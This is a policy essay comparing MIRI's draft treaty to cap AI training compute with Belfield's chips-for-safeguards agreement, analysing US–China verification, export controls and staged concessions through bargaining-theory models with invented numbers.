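MIRI's November 2025 draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think developers would probably lose control of such a system, and they want to postpone it until research has made it safe, which could take decades.

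The draft sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

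The ceiling is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The 750,000 H200s in the earlier example could complete a 10²⁴-operation training run in about an hour. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators should revise.

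Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s provide would have to keep the chips in a declared data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. An undeclared cluster of that size would also need about two years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, so using it for illegal training would be impractical.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and measurements of electricity use and network traffic to confirm that nobody was training a large new model. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

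Inspectors would also follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Chip sales between parties would be approved by default, while sales to countries outside the treaty would be denied by default. Any sale of machines for making AI chips, even to another party, would need the consent of both the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

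A limit on the calculations used in training becomes less effective if researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations. In the past, the number needed has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After two and a half years at that rate, one H100 could do what 16 could do at the start. The draft therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, faster AI chips and better ways of making those chips. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, keeping track of where they work and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

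### What would happen after a breach

A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. If its explanation did not settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The council could then call for sanctions or require the country to give up chips.

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the council, which would decide by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The negotiators of the Iran deal designed its snapback to prevent this kind of veto.

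The draft's other response is to allow force against a party when there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. Another party could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters cheating. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could count on the other to keep such a promise after an air strike.

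A party could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to remove or disable its large clusters. By contrast, the ABM Treaty let the United States leave with six months' notice and then build the defences it wanted.

### Access to chips in return for safeguards

The NPT, opened for signature in 1968, restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes applying the same principle to AI through a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that a new International AI Agency had not found compliant with the agency's safeguards.

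The safeguards would cover the largest training runs. A laboratory would notify its government before starting one, assess the risks, protect the model from theft and let outsiders test it. Data centres would report on how customers used their chips. A government could eventually block a run it considered too dangerous, but the agreement would set no fixed limit on the size of runs. Countries that complied could buy large numbers of chips and train ever larger models.

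Belfield describes four phases, which build on existing export controls:

1. Suppliers give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner.
2. Each owner becomes responsible for where the chip goes next, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features. One could estimate a chip's location from the time it takes to answer a signal. Another could disable the chip unless its supplier kept renewing a digital licence.
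4. Members withhold chips from countries that do not take part in the agency.

The chip industry suits this plan because many steps in production depend on only one to three companies, whereas the items that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so stockpiling them would not protect a country for long.

The agreement would share a weakness of the NPT, which many countries resent for dividing the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. It would also give excluded countries more reason to smuggle chips or make their own, although Belfield notes that export controls already do this.

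### What each country would give and get

| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gives | Its lead in building larger models, and access for Chinese inspectors | Advanced chips to any country that complies, and regulation of its own laboratories |
| The United States gets | A Chinese halt that it can check | Assurance about large training runs in countries that buy the chips |
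| China gives | Larger models, progress in chipmaking and secrecy about its data centres | Outside checks on its laboratories |
| China gets | An American halt, a veto and easier access to chips | A way to qualify for advanced chips |

MIRI's equal ceiling would help the country that is behind. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, but it could no longer use that advantage to train larger models, though its companies could still serve more customers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, but they think this is worth accepting because a superintelligence built by either country would threaten both.

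The restrictions on chip research would keep China's factories behind Taiwan's, and Washington could veto China's purchases of better machines. China would remain dependent on foreign chips, a dependence it tried to avoid by keeping most H200s out.

Belfield could reasonably present his agreement as an improvement for China, because Washington was then refusing to sell China any advanced chips. Since January 2026, Chinese companies have been able to buy H200s without their government accepting any safeguards on AI. The agreement would now have to offer chips better than the H200 to interest Beijing.

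Belfield thinks an agency of American allies, without China, is more likely, because of the general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. In that form, the agreement would mainly be a better-organised way of denying chips to China.

### Why AI is harder to cap than missiles

Almost every military technology has civilian uses, yet governments have managed to limit some of these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why some can be limited and others can't by looking at two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If this is hard, the two sides need closer inspections. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If it is widely used, inspectors will see secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.

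They tested the idea on 24 technologies:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: treaties faced few obstacles | Warships: treaties relied on intelligence instead of inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: countries accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology: almost no treaties |

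Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union were in it when they tried and failed to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and the Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Only close inspection could have settled such questions, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

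Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone too. The difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in the code, and no government wants to let a rival inspect code that it also uses elsewhere. They suggest regulating what countries do with AI instead of what they possess. But the other side can then respond only after the harm, and even then it may not know what happened.

MIRI's draft avoids part of the problem by applying the same ceiling to a hospital's model and an army's model, so inspectors do not have to tell them apart. Both countries would therefore lose useful civilian models. Inspectors would still have to distinguish training from inference, and to work in data centres that handle banking records or military plans. At sensitive sites, the draft allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. This eases the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe between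 detecting cheating and revealing secrets, but a government would also learn from it where cheating would be easiest.

The historical record does not directly test a chip treaty, because the 24 technologies are all weapons or vehicles that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They say that most of the excluded technologies would also fall into the dead zone, but that governments had less to gain from limiting them.

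A technology can also move out of the dead zone or closer to it. In 1964, Soviet space rockets and ICBMs used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the ICBMs were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so American analysts could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change made SALT I easier to verify, apart from any improvement in satellites. Engineers might be able to separate the uses of data centres in a similar way. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would let a company run models but make it very hard to train large ones.

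Current verification research suggests that inspectors could monitor large data centres but might miss small ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find sites with 10,000 H100s or more from their size, heat and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. Today's chips cannot reliably report their own use to a foreign government, and secure versions would probably take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off. Checking what finished models are doing is harder still. This seemed less urgent in August 2025, because existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research. Models now do a growing share of that research, so a treaty that covered only training would leave a larger gap.

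### Should the United States relax its controls first?

Both designs would deny chips to countries that stay outside. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason to join. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to strengthen their controls now so that they could later use those controls to enforce safeguards.

The argument for this order is that a country accepts limits when the alternative is a race it expects to lose. If Washington first let China catch up in compute, Beijing would have less reason to stop. Rivals in arms control normally give up weapons as part of a treaty rather than before one. On this view, the controls, which date from 2022, have also already done their diplomatic damage, and lifting them would give up the advantage they created without restoring China's trust.

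The opposing argument is that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China, but the two countries lack trust. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed chip controls to negotiate a pause in AI, so China has little reason to think that accepting a pause would end the controls. A government under embargo can see a request to stop training as part of the same effort to hold it back. Lifting a harmful measure may not restore all the lost trust, but it does more good than keeping the measure. The two countries fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had agreed to give China permanent normal trading status.

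Chinese statements fit the second view. Xi told Trump in September 2026 that their countries should not guard against each other over AI, and in November the Foreign Ministry called the remote-access rule economic coercion. But China would say this whether or not looser controls would make it more willing to accept limits.

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a University of Kansas student's essay published by China Focus, adds a more general reason for doubt. It cites the political scientist William Norris's argument that economic pressure works only if the target is the more dependent side, cannot buy the goods elsewhere and can tolerate making the concession. China has its own leverage through minerals, and it treats technological self-sufficiency as a vital interest. The essay argues that American controls strengthened this aim. It recommends starting with dangers that both governments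 already fear, such as AI that improves itself without human approval.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two arguments interact. Suppose a mutual cap on AI is worth 35 to China, and racing is worth 20 to it under chip controls and 40 without them. China then prefers the cap only while the controls last. But if racing under those controls is worth 80 to the United States and the cap only 65, the controls that make China willing to sign also give the United States a reason to refuse.

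If both governments come to fear a disaster and each subtracts 20 from the value of racing, the United States prefers the cap, at 65 to 60. China also prefers it, at 35 to 20, even without controls. Shared fear can therefore substitute for leverage. MIRI's draft depends on such fear, since Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is worried enough to sign it today.

Trust matters even when leverage is strong. China would get a payoff of only 10 if Washington abandoned the deal after China had fallen further behind. If China puts the chance of that at 60%, the cap's expected value drops from 35 to 20, which is no better than racing under controls.

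The historical evidence for the leverage argument is mixed. The Soviets refused a missile freeze in 1964, when they were far behind, and accepted one in 1972, after they had caught up. Fear of a race in missile defences did help persuade them to sign the ABM Treaty, but the United States limited its own defences in return. A chip embargo on China involves no comparable American restraint.

The events of 2026 weaken a claim on each side. China protested against the remote-access rule, so new controls still cause diplomatic friction, whether or not the old ones still do. But Xi met Trump three days after Washington released the rule, so renewed denial did not stop the talks. Permission to buy H200s also did not produce any known Chinese concession on AI.

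Relaxing controls unconditionally therefore looks like a poor way to start, because the United States would deliver chips and get nothing specific in return. But controls give China a reason to accept limits only if it knows which limits would end the controls and believes that Washington would keep its word.

### Releasing access in stages

Neither design has a timetable for exchanging access for limits. Scher and colleagues sketch a path from a joint declaration, through exchanges of information and tests of verification, to the full treaty, but they do not include the lifting of export controls. Belfield's phases concern the tracking and control of chips. A combined deal could link the two, for example like this:

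| Stage | Limits on both countries | Checks | Access for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare data centres with more than 10,000 H100 equivalents and announce large training runs | Satellites and electricity data | Renting chips in declared data centres abroad |
| 2 | No training run larger than the largest so far | Inspectors at declared sites | Batches of H200s for declared sites |
| 3 | A lower ceiling, and declaration of smaller data centres | Inspectors and secure chips | Batches of newer chips |
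| 4 | The full treaty limits | Permanent monitoring | Routine approval of chips, with chipmaking machines case by case |

Access that is easiest to withdraw comes first. A supplier can end a rental contract almost immediately, while a delivered chip stays useful for a few years and a chipmaking machine for many more. Scher and colleagues give a similar reason for treating chipmaking machines more strictly than chips.

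Small batches limit each side's loss if the deal fails. If the United States promised 400,000 chips in eight equal batches and China broke the ceiling after the second, China would have 100,000 of them. If Washington broke the deal instead, China would have given up only a few months of larger training runs. China could release minerals on the same schedule, replacing two-month suspensions with licences that last for years. Iran, by contrast, had to make most of its nuclear concessions in 2015 before it received any sanctions relief.

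The two governments would also have to agree on who decides that a stage is complete. If Washington decided alone, it could hold back chips because of an unrelated quarrel. If both had a veto, either could stop the process. Inspectors could instead certify each stage, and the licences would then take effect automatically unless the United States publicly withdrew from the deal. Congress would have to accept this in advance. Otherwise, it could change the terms, as it did with Nixon's trade agreement.

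The second stage would favour the United States, because a freeze at the current level preserves the leader's advantage. In compensation, China would get access to more chips. Washington might want those chips to require a digital licence that it could stop renewing, but China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about hidden switches of this kind. Scher and colleagues mention a more equal version, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's large clusters, though both militaries would probably hate it.

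A harder problem is that Beijing has shown limited interest in what the early stages offer. It let in few H200 chips, and it would probably value chipmaking machines much more. The machines come last because the United States could not undo the effects of supplying them, so China would have to accept several rounds of limits before receiving them.

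## How each kind of concession changes the next bargain

If China could buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, it would enter every later negotiation in a stronger position. It could promise not to use that strength to demand more, but nobody could hold it to the promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which two sides fail to make a deal that would benefit both because one cannot guarantee how it will behave once its power has grown.

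### Concessions that strengthen the recipient

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states dividing a territory. In each round, one state demands a share, and the other accepts or goes to war. Territory provides soldiers and supplies, so a state that gains land in one round has a better chance of winning a war in the next and can demand more.

One might expect the other state to fight at once. Fearon found that it usually gives way, a little at a time, because each demand is just small enough to make war not worth its cost. In the simplest version, a state with 60% of the territory has a 60% chance of winning. The demanding state then takes an extra share of

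c(1 − δ)²

in each round. Here c is the other state's cost of war, measured in rounds of income from the whole territory, and δ is the weight it gives to income one round later. If c is 2 and δ is 0.9, the demanding state takes 2% of the territory each time. Starting from an equal split, it has everything after 25 rounds.

If land had no effect on power, the demanding state could take c(1 − δ), or 20%, in one step and would then stop. Because land does affect power, the other state resists large demands more firmly, but the demanding state keeps making small ones.

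In other versions, the process can stop. If extra land only slightly improves the odds of winning, the concessions lead to a stable and roughly equal division. If extra land improves the odds a lot, the state that starts with more land ends up with nearly all of it.

Nobody knows which version AI resembles. America's large advantage in compute has so far given it a lead of only months, which suggests that extra compute shifts power fairly modestly.

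### When gradual concession fails

Peace in Fearon's model depends on three conditions:

- Neither state likes taking risks for their own sake.
- The states can divide what they are disputing as finely as they like.
- Power changes smoothly, so a small concession changes the odds of winning a war only a little.

If any of these fails, war can follow. A small mountain pass, for example, may give its owner a large military advantage. The state that wants the pass would gladly promise to ask for nothing more, but its rival has no reason to believe the promise and may fight to keep the pass. Even then, war breaks out only if one side would rather fight than live with the existing division forever. When two states are equally good at turning resources into military strength, this happens only if power is moderately out of balance.

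Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule. Bargaining fails when power shifts in one round by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and that one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

In Fearon's model of mountain passes, even a small jump in power can cause war between patient states, because a one-time loss from fighting is small compared with an endless future of benefits. Powell qualifies this result. If war does lasting damage, only a large jump is enough to cause it. For example, if war destroys 20% of the stakes, a rise in power of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

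Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups, civil wars and disputes over domestic policy, so it does not depend on armies. A breakdown in US–China bargaining over chips would more likely lead to an embargo and an unrestrained race than to a war. But a government would still have reason to refuse a concession if the resulting shift in power outweighed what the deal saved.

AI might produce a sudden jump of this kind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips that enforce rules on their own use, discusses how AI could speed up AI research and quickly give the leading country an enormous advantage. Its rivals might take military action to prevent this. If chip sales brought a buyer close to such a jump, the seller could not safely treat each new shipment as a small concession.

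### Bargaining over power itself

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not reassure its rival by giving up some of its future strength. In his model, states bargain over weapons as well as territory, and war never occurs, however large the expected shift in power. If a state's chance of winning was about to rise by 40 percentage points, it could scrap enough weapons to limit the rise to 20. Its rival would not have to trust its intentions, because the weapons would be gone.

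Chadefaux's examples include the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The American navy was growing fast and would soon have overtaken Britain's, which caused serious tension between the two countries. The treaty limited the fleets of five powers and required the destruction of 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones.

He also explains why such bargains can fail. A state cannot hand over its experience or knowledge. Some sources of power also make a country richer, and he suggests China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival may become vulnerable to another. Domestic opponents may resist, and a later leader may abandon the deal. Bargaining is also harder when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does.

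Several of these problems apply to AI. A cap on compute would also limit civilian uses. No government can scrap what its researchers know, and a cap that covered only the United States and China would help other countries catch up.

A state can also trade its restraint for something else. Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, studies countries that could build nuclear weapons and rivals that offer them concessions not to. In his model, a country refrains from building without any concessions if building would cost too much or provoke an attack. Otherwise, its ability to build can win it concessions, as Iran's did in 2015.

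According to the abstract of a Stanford talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), one reason countries may build the bomb anyway is that they expect to lose the ability later. Once they do, nobody has to offer concessions in return for their restraint. By the same logic, if Washington keeps tightening its chip controls while asking for a cap, China may hurry to build what it can before the next restriction.

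The rising power could also be the United States. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how an America with overwhelmingly powerful AI could convince other countries that it would not exploit them. America could write respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models are trained to follow, but current training methods do not always make models obey such rules.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a stronger assurance. The leading country would put copies of its model on secure chips in other countries, which could then use the model privately. This would be a transfer of power in Chadefaux's sense, and it would work as an assurance because the leader could not take the copies back.

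### An illustration with numbers

Selling access and agreeing on a cap affect the next bargain differently. In this illustration with invented numbers, a seller and a buyer of chips divide 1 unit of benefits each year, with 0.7 going to the seller and 0.3 to the buyer. Each spends 0.05 a year racing the other. Each year's benefits count for 0.9 of the previous year's, so receiving 1 unit every year, starting next year, is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9 today.

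Suppose that access to the seller's chips would raise the buyer's share from 0.3 to 0.4 from next year on. The seller would lose 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, and the buyer would gain the same amount. The buyer might offer 0.9 for access, but it has only 0.3 this year, so it would have to transfer the remaining 0.6 later, at about 0.067 a year. Once it was strong enough to claim 0.4, it would have no reason to continue the transfers, and the seller refuses because it can foresee this.

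Ten small sales could succeed where one large sale fails. If each sale raised the buyer's share by 0.01, the seller would lose 0.09, which the buyer could pay immediately. Delivering chips in stages has the same advantage, as long as no single batch causes a jump in power.

The illustration treats the total as fixed, which biases it against trade. If access also made the total grow, the seller could gain even with a smaller share. A seller whose share fell from 70% to 60% would break even if the total grew by about 17%.

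Now suppose both states accept a cap that ends the race and leaves their shares unchanged. Each saves 0.05 a year starting this year, which is worth 0.5. The next bargain begins with the same balance of power as the last one.

Finally, if both sides relax their controls equally, for instance by exchanging chips for minerals, their shares stay the same and both advance faster. They may also become richer, but each still has to spend at least 0.05 a year to keep up with the other.

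| Deal | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Buyer's share afterwards | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access without payment | −0.9 | +0.9 | 0.4 | Continues |
| Mutual cap | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.3 | Stops |
| Equal relaxation | Benefits of trade | Benefits of trade | 0.3 | Continues |

Racing can be dangerous as well as expensive. Powell shows that a state may choose war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A cap that reduced this risk would be worth more than the money it saved.

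A cap has a commitment problem too, because either side may cheat. Suppose a cheater gains 0.1 a year from next year until its rival catches up, and the race then continues for good, so the cheater loses the 0.5 it would have saved. Cheating leaves it worse off if the rival catches up within seven years, since the gains are then worth at most 0.47, but better off if catching up takes eight years, since they are then worth 0.51.

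Caring more about the future makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make a deal harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. If they expect the terms to last, each has more reason to hold out for better ones. A permanent clause worth 0.02 a year is worth 0.2 in total to a state that values each year's benefits at 0.9 times the previous year's, and 0.4 if the factor is 0.95. This may help explain why Washington and Beijing find it easier to extend a truce for two months than to negotiate a permanent treaty.

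### The case for deals about access

The illustration assumes that each state can tell whether the other is keeping to the cap. For AI, this would probably require inspectors in data centres. An access deal is much easier to monitor, and neither government has to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. Washington knows how many chips it has licensed, and Chinese companies know whether their gallium shipments have cleared customs.

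Suspended controls can also serve as hostages because governments can restore them quickly. In trade, a hostage is something valuable that a party will lose if it breaks a deal. In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) studied how hostages can support exchange between parties that do not fully trust each other. Under the Busan truce, Chinese companies would lose access to American goods if the affiliates rule returned, and American manufacturers would lose minerals if China restored its wider rare-earth controls.

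Suppose breaking the truce would bring one country a one-time gain of 0.2, but it would lose 0.05 a year from the restored controls, starting next year. If it could never replace the lost supplies, it would lose 0.45 in total, so it would have good reason to keep the truce even if it did not trust or like the other country.

The hostage is imperfect because restoring the embargo gives the victim nothing and costs its own exporters sales, so the victim may hesitate to carry out the threat. If the violator had pledged money instead, the victim could keep it as compensation.

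Even so, mutual dependence makes a complete break expensive for both sides, and the truce has held for more than a year. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption was already reshaping American strategy. The article treats this as a weakness, but it is also evidence that the threat of losing access can restrain a great power. That threat may discourage legitimate security measures as well as breaches of a deal.

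A government may also gain by limiting its own use of denial. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant country that can threaten to cut others off from its goods or financial services. The other countries expect this and build alternatives, even inefficient ones. If the dominant country can commit to fewer threats, more countries stay in its network. This leaves it with more power than if it had threatened them freely, and the other countries are better off too.

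In a related argument about the World Trade Organization, the political scientist Allison Carnegie says that states trade and invest less when they fear extortion, and that the organisation's rules help by raising the penalty for breaking a promise. CSIS's proposed guardrails for export controls would serve a similar purpose for chips and minerals.

### How hostages lose their value

A control deters a breach only while the other side needs what it would lose. In the illustration, a country that breaks the truce for a gain of 0.2 loses 0.45 if it can never replace the supplies. If it can replace them after six years, it loses 0.21, just enough to deter it. If it can replace them after five, it loses 0.18, less than it gains by breaking the truce. Stockpiles also weaken deterrence because they postpone the first losses.

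How much two countries trade is therefore a poor measure of their leverage. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly measured dependence by trade flows, although a country's dependence is determined by how easily it could find other buyers and suppliers. The paper also finds that trade balances explain almost none of the difference in power between countries.

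A dominant supplier's leverage can fall quickly when it first loses market share. Clayton and colleagues calculate that a supplier with 95% of a market has much more power than one with 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere can give a medium-sized country a workable alternative. If their model is right, Beijing may have lost more leverage than one would expect from the recent drop in China's share of rare-earth refining, from over 90% to 85%. However, a country as large as the United States would need more than a small alternative supply.

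American leverage is under pressure too. Tech Policy Press reports that Beijing is funding several ways around the restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including prototype machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Low yields and high costs still hold Chinese chipmakers back. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that better algorithms let developers do more with each chip.

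But shrinking leverage can still be large. One expert told The Cipher Brief that the controls place a heavy extra burden on Chinese AI development even with current smuggling, and that chips that can verify their location could make smuggling negligible. Chinese companies' continued demand for restricted chips supports the first claim.

Trying to escape dependence is a normal response to this kind of deal. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, each country protects itself by cutting all ties with the dominant one, which leaves everyone poorer. China's refusal of most H200s is a milder form of the same behaviour.

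Chips the seller has already delivered further weaken the threat of a cutoff. In the illustration, a buyer with these chips keeps its share of 0.4 until they wear out or become obsolete. The threat is therefore weakest just after a large delivery, when the buyer has the most to gain from breaking its promises.

### When access stabilizes and when a cap does not

Relaxing denial can stabilize a competition if access depends on a cap. Suppose the buyer in the illustration is catching up on its own and will have a share of 0.38 instead of 0.3 from next year if the race continues. That gain is worth 0.08 × 9 = 0.72. The buyer would refuse a cap that froze its share at 0.3, because the cap would save it only 0.5.

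The seller then offers enough access to raise the buyer's share to 0.34, but only as long as both keep to the cap. The buyer accepts because it gains 0.36 from access and saves 0.5 on racing, a total of 0.86. The seller gives up 0.36 but saves 0.5, for a net gain of 0.14, compared with a loss of 0.72 without a deal. The race stops, and the next bargain starts from 0.34 instead of 0.38. If the buyer broke the cap, it would also lose its access, provided the seller could still withdraw it.

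Rented compute meets this condition better than ordinary chips do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that delivered chips could meet it too if they blocked large new training runs from starting unless several countries approved. Each government would then keep some control over the other's largest runs after the sale, but only if neither could disable the mechanism.

A cap, on the other hand, does little to stabilize a competition if the two sides can race in some other way, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with multiple warheads after SALT I. Suppose that a cap on training runs saves each state 0.05 a year, but each spends 0.04 of that on better algorithms. The cap is then worth only 0.1 to each instead of 0.5. If the buyer is better at algorithms and its share rises by just 0.02 from next year, the seller loses 0.18, which is more than the cap is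 worth to it, and would have done better without the cap.

Chatham House's point about algorithms therefore weakens the case for a simple cap on compute as well as for export controls. It recommends that the United States and its allies combine limits on training compute with checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud and how they use them. A treaty would need similarly broad measures that apply to both sides.

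*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers capping military forces at roughly their current size instead. Other countries could verify such a cap fairly easily, because turning better AI into more weapons requires visible construction. But a country with much better AI might still gain an advantage through strategy, cyberattacks or persuasion, none of which requires larger forces.
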